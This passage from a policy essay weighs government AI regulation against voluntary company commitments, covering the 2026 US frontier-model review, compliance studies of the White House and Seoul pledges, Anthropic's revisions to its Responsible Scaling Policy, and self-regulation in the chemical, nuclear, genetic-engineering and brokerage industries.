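If the harm is irreversible, even a permanent rule is better than waiting when the chance of danger is above 12%. If the government can repeal the rule, the threshold falls to about 6%. The early internet is therefore an imperfect guide to regulating AI. Legislators could watch what went wrong online and respond later, but withdrawing an AI model would not stop a pandemic it had helped start.

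Howard would point out that rules can also do irreversible damage by giving a few companies a lead that nobody can take away. If the permanent rule cost more than $100 billion over the two periods, waiting would again be the better choice. Governments should therefore prefer rules that are easy to repeal. A duty to publish safety tests is easier to undo than a licensing agency, which soon has staff and protected companies that want to keep it.

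Rules that delay AI can also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Barnett noted in a comment on Tabarrok's essay that about 0.7% of people die each year. On this estimate, someone who cares mainly about people alive today should accept a one-year pause only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. This estimate of the deaths caused by delay is high, because it seems to assume that AI would otherwise soon prevent nearly all deaths. Kokotajlo thought a pause at the right moment would reduce the risk by at least ten points. Barnett found it plausible that a pause could reduce it by more than 0.7 points but doubted the explanations people had given of how.

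### The American model review of 2026

The Trump administration's review of frontier models has given critics of government new evidence. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that on 2 June Trump signed an order nearly identical to one shelved in May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to measure models' hacking abilities through a classified process. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

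The law website Just Security pointed out that the 30 days run until release to those partners, not to the public. A developer and the government could agree to keep a model within that group indefinitely.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department then applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in July. The Center, a left-leaning research organisation that often opposes Trump, concludes that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only.

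The administration finalised the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by 10 September. The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out, Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

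On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they accepted that some details might need to stay secret but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. Another group, Protect Democracy, requested the records and sued. The government handed over 132 pages that revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

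Several of Howard's fears came true here. Officials influenced who could use the best models, and the biggest companies learned the rules first. Yet Congress had not passed a licensing law, and the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Once a model's abilities alarmed officials, they used the powers they already had. Leaving safety to the companies meant that officials still intervened, but without published standards.

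The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and the scope for favouritism, since a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

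A critic of regulation can reply that a statute would give the same officials firmer powers. That is a good reason to worry about licensing, even with judicial oversight. It is a much weaker objection to California's SB 53, which requires companies to publish and follow their safety frameworks but does not let officials choose which models the public may use. The 2026 review is therefore strong evidence against official discretion without published rules, but only weak evidence against regulation in general.

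### Narrow laws and preparation

Legal scholar Peter Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation but supports laws aimed only at catastrophic risk. His *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) defended New York's RAISE Act as the bill then stood. That version applied to companies spending at least $100 million on training, let them choose their own precautions and barred lawsuits by private parties. Opponents complained of vague terms, an under-resourced attorney general, unsuitable penalties and too few auditors. Salib replied that one could say much the same of any law. He argued that to justify rejecting this one, opponents had to describe a better law and show that Congress was likely to pass it.

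Congress still has not passed one. Salib also expected states to copy a good law rather than write incompatible ones, and the laws in California and New York are fairly similar. But narrow laws may achieve little. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, another LessWrong post, predicts that they would reduce the danger of misaligned AI only slightly, though they could make governments more likely to notice an early warning.

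Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare without heavy regulation for now. Their plan includes confidential reports to the government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and better security for model weights. Governments would also spend heavily on hiring experts and testing models. The burden on companies could be small. Under a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

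Preparation matters because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years. In the two-period example, if the government needs the whole second period to build an agency, waiting leads to $40 billion of expected harm, even when a rule would stop further harm. Acting at once would cost $36 billion. If the government can be ready by spending $1 billion now, waiting costs only $27 billion. But preparation doesn't help if the first disaster is irreversible, since the government would still be waiting when it happened. Winter and Bullock accept that stricter rules may become necessary, but they don't say exactly what evidence should trigger them.

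A survey of experts gives defenders of voluntary measures some support. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study for the research organisation RAND, in which 24 American specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. The specialists judged voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They judged mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

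The panel wasn't enthusiastic about any of the measures. It rated most of them uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. An expert could therefore have rated a mandatory standard poorly because they thought Congress would never pass it, even if they believed it would work. The study also predates the Hugging Face breach and the first state frontier AI law in America. Illinois has since ordered audits of AI developers, so at least one of the measures at the bottom of the list was politically possible.

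## Whether promises without penalties are kept

Governments can leave safety to the companies only if the companies keep their promises when nobody can punish them for breaking one. Frontier developers have made many such promises since 2023, and they seem to have kept many of the easier ones. Anthropic's promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind was potentially the most demanding, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

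### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found faults, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such law, so by that standard most of the promises still apply.

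The wording of the July text left large gaps. Clauses about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 had very few obligations under them. The September signatories accepted a stricter version, which covered any model more powerful than the company's own existing best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. They then searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

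The average score was 53%, and no company met all 30 indicators.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

(The averages that Wang and colleagues report come out right only if Adobe scored 50%, so its 37% is probably a misprint.)

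The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and 11 companies met none.

But a zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may have excellent security and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Only one of the eight promises committed companies to publish anything. Some signatories also train few models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its leading models at the time, so it had less to protect.

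The scores are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that exaggerated its precautions would have scored well. Companies also got some points without effort. Eight got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they had no models that produced either. All 16 got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they all belonged to the same government consortium.

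Nobody can therefore calculate a rate of broken promises from the 53%. But the study does show that almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what the signatories had promised.

The missing evidence is more damaging where a company promised to publish information, because it can only keep that promise in public. OpenAI, the highest scorer, missed two of the seven indicators on public reporting because the researchers found no adequate account of its model's limitations or suitable uses.

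The scores also fit the theory of external costs fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting employees who might steal or leak its secrets, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government. Half the companies showed no sign of rewarding outsiders who reported faults in their AI systems. Companies might keep programmes for monitoring employees secret, but they normally publicise rewards, so silence about rewards is stronger evidence that none exist.

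### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments asked for commitments that were easier to check. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would say at what point a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or release the model if it couldn't keep the risks below that point.

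In 2025, METR reviewed published frameworks from 12 companies, all among the 20 signatories, and found no common threshold for a dangerous capability. So most signatories published a framework, including nearly all the leading American developers. A substantial minority did not, even though they could decide what it said.

It is easy to verify whether a company has published what it promised to, but much harder to judge whether it would really cancel a model. A company can also avoid reaching its own threshold for cancelling one by raising that threshold.

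Chinese companies have made similar promises at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to hack and to copy themselves, but did not publish the results. Outsiders therefore know as little about whether DeepSeek kept its promise as they do about most companies' security for model weights.

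### What the companies would have done anyway

A company can keep a promise without the promise having any effect. If 16 companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and 12 do, but 11 of those 12 were already testing, a scorecard would show 75% compliance even though the promise changed only one company's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues found some signs of this. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that signed in September. The early group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, those companies had less to change. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did for each promise, partly so that readers can tell what changed because of the promise.

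The best evidence that promises change behaviour comes from Anthropic's review of its own safety framework. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous content because it needed them to meet the standard it had set itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months after Anthropic published its framework. Anthropic is judging its own work here, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. But the review also lists several ways the framework failed, which makes the favourable parts easier to believe.

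Anthropic has also admitted to small breaches. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of others. It judged that none of this had made its models significantly less safe. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but the episode shows how much freedom a company has when it writes the rule, reports the breach and decides on the remedy.

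Even a promise to continue an existing practice can be valuable if it stops the company from dropping the practice once it becomes expensive. A fair test of voluntary promises therefore needs a case where keeping one became more expensive.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made such a promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, calls this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

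Nine versions of the policy had appeared by July 2026. The promise changed most in these three:

| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | What it would do if a rival was careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | Keep to its own standard |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a model in training needed stronger security that was not yet ready | Possibly lower its safeguards, while publicly admitting the danger and pressing for regulation |
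| 3.0, February 2026 | Only for the most capable models, and only if it was clearly ahead or all its close rivals were careful | No promise to delay |

In a footnote to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. It wanted to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because the others have. But in a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections and this seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk.

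OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when a new version of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer. So by May 2025 both companies had kept their promises but reserved the right to weaken them in the situation that a race would produce.

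In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will try to bring about the industry-wide measures, "but we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two promises to delay remain, both for models that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams:

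- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

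Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Competition discourages caution most in that situation, so outsiders would have most wanted a promise there. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic did accept some new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases obtain a public review from outside experts. If it relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify taking a risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults about the policy, must both approve the report. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Outsiders can now learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but the policy restricts those risks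 less.

The promises about procedure lasted longer than the promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that procedural commitments such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy appeared in all the earlier versions. Version 3.0 still includes the officer. Appointing one is a small burden for a company, whereas it could lose the lead by pausing.

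### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which no company can produce a good outcome alone. If one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but that it looked likely enough to prepare for.

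In the announcement, Anthropic described three further difficulties:

1. The tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a slower laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available.
2. Governments had not responded as it had hoped. Anthropic had expected the crossing of a threshold to persuade them to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
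3. Some of the protections planned for later models might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic noted that it could have solved the problem quietly by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy's July 2026 version still includes the sentence in which Anthropic declines to make a unilateral commitment.

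### Honest updating or a broken promise

Anthropic's defenders can say that it behaved as an honest company should. It had always described the policy as a document that would change. It announced the change before needing to rely on it, gave reasons, and published the old versions beside the new one. If a pause by the most careful developer would only let a less careful one take the lead, keeping the promise could make everybody less safe, and the company would be following a rule it had learned was mistaken.

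Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it did not drop the promise out of a complete unwillingness to slow down. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although nothing in the policy required it to.

Critics can reply that Anthropic also had rival developers in 2023, and had considered this excuse and rejected it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member explains that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him because he knew that the Sirens' song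 would make him want to steer towards them.

Critics can also point out that Anthropic twice loosened or replaced a standard at about the time the standard began to matter. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger security standard, it narrowed that standard to no longer cover threats from sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic called the revision minor. On 10 February 2026, it reported growing difficulty in ruling out that its models had reached a capability threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold. Anthropic still published the risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so it didn't use the change to escape that duty.

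Both accounts could be true. Anthropic may have changed its mind for good reasons that it found persuasive only when keeping the promise threatened to become expensive. Either way, the case for voluntary responsibility is weaker. If Anthropic was insincere, governments should not rely on companies' promises. If it was sincere, then a company that wanted to keep its promise concluded that competition and government inaction made doing so unwise, and a less committed company would be even less likely to keep one.

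Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in the policy that dropped the promise. It writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. National regulation would be one way to do this.

### Scorecards and the statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision to drop the promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark,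 and the Center counted more than 1,000 within a week. Some were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they probably had different objections to the company.

Anthropic looks better in scorecards that compare it with its rivals. It came second of 16 in the White House study. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, put it at the top of the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The institute's panel of experts graded eight developers, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over very powerful AI.

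The panel grades companies on what it thinks they ought to do, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company broke a promise. The institute is also not a neutral judge, since Tegmark is its president. But the statement and the index are compatible, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe.

Anthropic attracted this criticism partly because it had once promised more than other developers. A company that never promised to pause cannot break that promise, so executives elsewhere may decide to promise as little as possible. Yet public criticism is the only penalty for breaking most voluntary promises, and without it companies would have no reason to keep their word when doing so became expensive.

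### When a law stands behind the promise

A law can penalize companies for breaking their safety promises without specifying what they must promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to train a more capable model until any access to the weights requires two people's approval, but then falls behind schedule and starts training anyway. Before 2026, it might have faced only bad publicity, or perhaps a lawsuit for misleading people. Now the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework.

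SB 53 is much weaker against a company that changes its promise before acting. A company that amends its framework and publishes its reasons before it starts training has not violated the framework. The law can therefore punish a quiet breach, but it would not have prevented an open revision like Anthropic's. It does require the company to explain the change publicly, which Anthropic did voluntarily.

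Companies also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary framework with its own definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore keep a cautious document for the regulator and put its more ambitious promises elsewhere. The compliance framework is the better guide to what a company must do, even if its voluntary policy is more impressive.

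The size of the penalty matters too. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if keeping it costs less than breaking it. If a month's delay would cost such a developer $100 million, the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation will not persuade it to wait. The fine has more effect when it comes with a public finding that the company broke its word, or when victims can use that finding in a lawsuit. For promises that cost little to keep, such as reporting an incident on time, $1 million may be enough.

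The European Union links promises to law in another way. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that refuse to sign must prove their compliance by other means. Because the legal duty applies either way, the code is much harder to abandon than the White House commitments.

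### The Joint Commitment so far

It is too early to score the companies on the Joint Commitment of September 2026, because their first deadlines fall on 31 December. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories. All of them except xAI also made the 2023 promises, and those five scored between 50% (Nvidia) and 83% (OpenAI) in the White House study.

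The new accord corrects some of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the old one. They wanted promises to be precise, to suit the kind of company making them, and to let the public check the results. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date, but the 2023 signatories made promises like "advancing privacy", which a company could claim to have kept by doing almost anything. The Dumfries House Principles are just as vague in calling for "prudence at the frontier".

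The accord has improved less on the other two points. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same four layers of control as companies that mainly build models. The auditors are to report to a committee of each company's board. If their findings are not published, the public will learn in January which companies hired an auditor, but not what the auditors found.

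## What voluntary schemes did in other industries

Other dangerous industries have tried to manage their own risks for much longer than AI companies, and their results have varied widely. Chemical manufacturers that promised to pollute less cleaned up their factories no faster than companies that had promised nothing. Nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants, and the main study of it concluded that it was a great success. Genetic engineers stopped some experiments until they could agree on precautions. American stockbrokers work under an arrangement that AI policy papers now often use as a model, though it is not really voluntary.

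### Chemicals

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so careful companies shared the blame for careless ones. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

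Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association promised to follow the ten principles and more than 100 management practices of its Responsible Care programme (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). The rules specified practices rather than results, so a member had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to comply with the programme, and antitrust law limited the other penalties it could use. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks work in much the same way.

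Outsiders could measure whether the promise was working, because American factories had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government. King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and checked whether members improved faster than non-members.

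In King and Lenox's main analysis, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, they found no significant difference. They were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that non-members had made too.

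A weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to join. If companies that found it hard to clean up joined to get help, their slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, pressure from local officials on a company's plant in New Jersey may lead the whole company to join Responsible Care, but it doesn't directly change emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana. Any change in the Louisiana plant's emissions is then more likely to be an effect of membership.

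Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase offset more than three years of cuts. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no effect on average, and an increase of 7–9% only in some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that a company's plants do not pass cleaner technology on to each other.

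The same two economists found the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still avoided $180 million in losses a year.

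This is the most encouraging evidence for voluntary responsibility in the chemical industry's record, because an AI catastrophe would be more like an explosion than like steady pollution. But the most likely explanation for the difference is that companies have more to gain from preventing explosions. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company benefits from learning how other members prevent one, even if nobody forces it to. It gains much less from cutting emissions that drift over the neighbours. If that is right, Responsible Care helped only where companies already bore much of the harm themselves, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders.

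All these results come from years when nobody outside a company had to check its claims. By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry official in The Duke Chronicle (2002). King and Lenox's research may have contributed to the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited their work with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

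### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed the plant and insurers had covered it, but neither prevented the accident. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined.

The political scientist Joseph Rees told its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' shared position after Three Mile Island. Another meltdown at the worst-run plant might lead the government to close all the others, so every company had a stake in how its neighbours ran their reactors. The institute turned that stake into pressure in several steps:

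1. A team of institute staff and engineers from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and questioning them.
2. The institute grades the plant and tells its managers what to fix.
3. The chief executives of all the companies meet once a year behind closed doors, where they learn each other's grades. An executive with a bad grade has to face colleagues whose own businesses that plant endangers.
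4. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
5. If a company still doesn't improve, the institute can go to the commission, which can shut the plant down.

The last step matters because the others sometimes fail. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the company's directors a damning report, and its top executives soon left. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and one of those cases had ended in a shutdown.

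Rees thought the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox report that he also explained why it could do what Responsible Care could not. It had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Electricity companies usually had local monopolies, so one could teach another its safety methods without fear of losing customers to it.

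Nobody can say exactly how much safer the institute made the industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in their draft that when nearly every company joins a programme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement may be due to regulation. Both organisations missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

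The institute is still the best example a defender of voluntary responsibility could choose. Companies founded it without an order from Congress, and it provided something official inspectors had not. Its inspectors can be frank because they do not publish their reports. But it supplemented a powerful regulator, so a government that cited it as a reason to have no AI regulator would be copying only half of the arrangement.

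### Genetic engineering

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. By then biologists could join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put them into bacteria. The letter asked them not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins, and not to insert DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The signatories feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. No law required scientists to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they did so everywhere.

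About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. These precautions included more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would still postpone the most dangerous experiments.

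The government was involved almost from the beginning. Berg's letter had asked the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, to set up an advisory committee. The committee first met the day after the conference. In June 1976, less than two years after the letter, the agency issued guidelines. A scientist who broke them could lose public funding. The guidelines did not legally bind companies that took no federal money, although many said they would follow them.

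The scientists' pause was easier to keep than a pause in frontier AI would be. It covered a few kinds of experiment for several months, everyone waited together, and no laboratory had billions of dollars at stake. Even so, in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier of DNA that the agency had not yet certified under its rules. They later repeated the work with an approved one.

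The epidemics people had feared never happened, and the agency began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. The experiments were probably much safer than people had thought, so the absence of epidemics doesn't prove that the precautions worked. But the episode does show that scientists can stop experiments before anyone has been hurt, and that officials can loosen rules as they learn more.

### The brokers' organisation and its AI counterparts

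The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, has more than 3,000 member firms. A firm must belong to it to trade securities for customers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how it works. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. It inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or make it repay customers. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court. Changes to FINRA's rules also go through the SEC.

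The brokers' case therefore does not support voluntary responsibility, because the state makes compliance compulsory, even though companies supply much of the expertise and all of the money.

The organisation has had failures too. In the 1990s, Nasdaq dealers turned out to be avoiding half of the possible price steps, which kept their margins high. The SEC then required more outsiders on the organisation's governing board. Both the organisation and the SEC missed Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud for years. Thomas thinks a frontier developer would find it harder to hide, because an AI version of the body might have only a dozen members. But each member would also have far more influence over the body than a typical broker has.

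Several people proposed such a body for AI in 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes that it test frontier models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organisation. Thomas returned to the subject in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, which covers enforcement in more detail than the other two.

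| Proposal | What a developer does before a release | What makes it comply |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Shares the model voluntarily up to 30 days earlier; later, must pass the tests to sell it in the United States | Nothing at first; later, loss of the American market |
| Google | Declares that it has followed its own published safety framework | Binding rules under a federal agency with a veto, but the paper names no penalties |
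| Thomas | Passes the body's safety tests, which also apply to models for internal use | Fines, suspension of a model or a ban, with appeals to the agency and the courts |

Hassabis's proposal starts close to voluntary responsibility and later moves close to licensing. He says the change could come quickly once the tests have been shown to work, but he doesn't say who would decide that they work. Google's paper describes binding rules in general, but its proposed audits are lenient. Auditors would see a fixed set of documents, the company could correct faults before the auditors finished their report, and the report would stay confidential. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, which introduces the paper, Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary".

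Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. The supervising agency could ask for a rule on a particular danger and write one itself if the body failed to respond. Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. In the meantime, the president could sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets companies cooperate on national defence.

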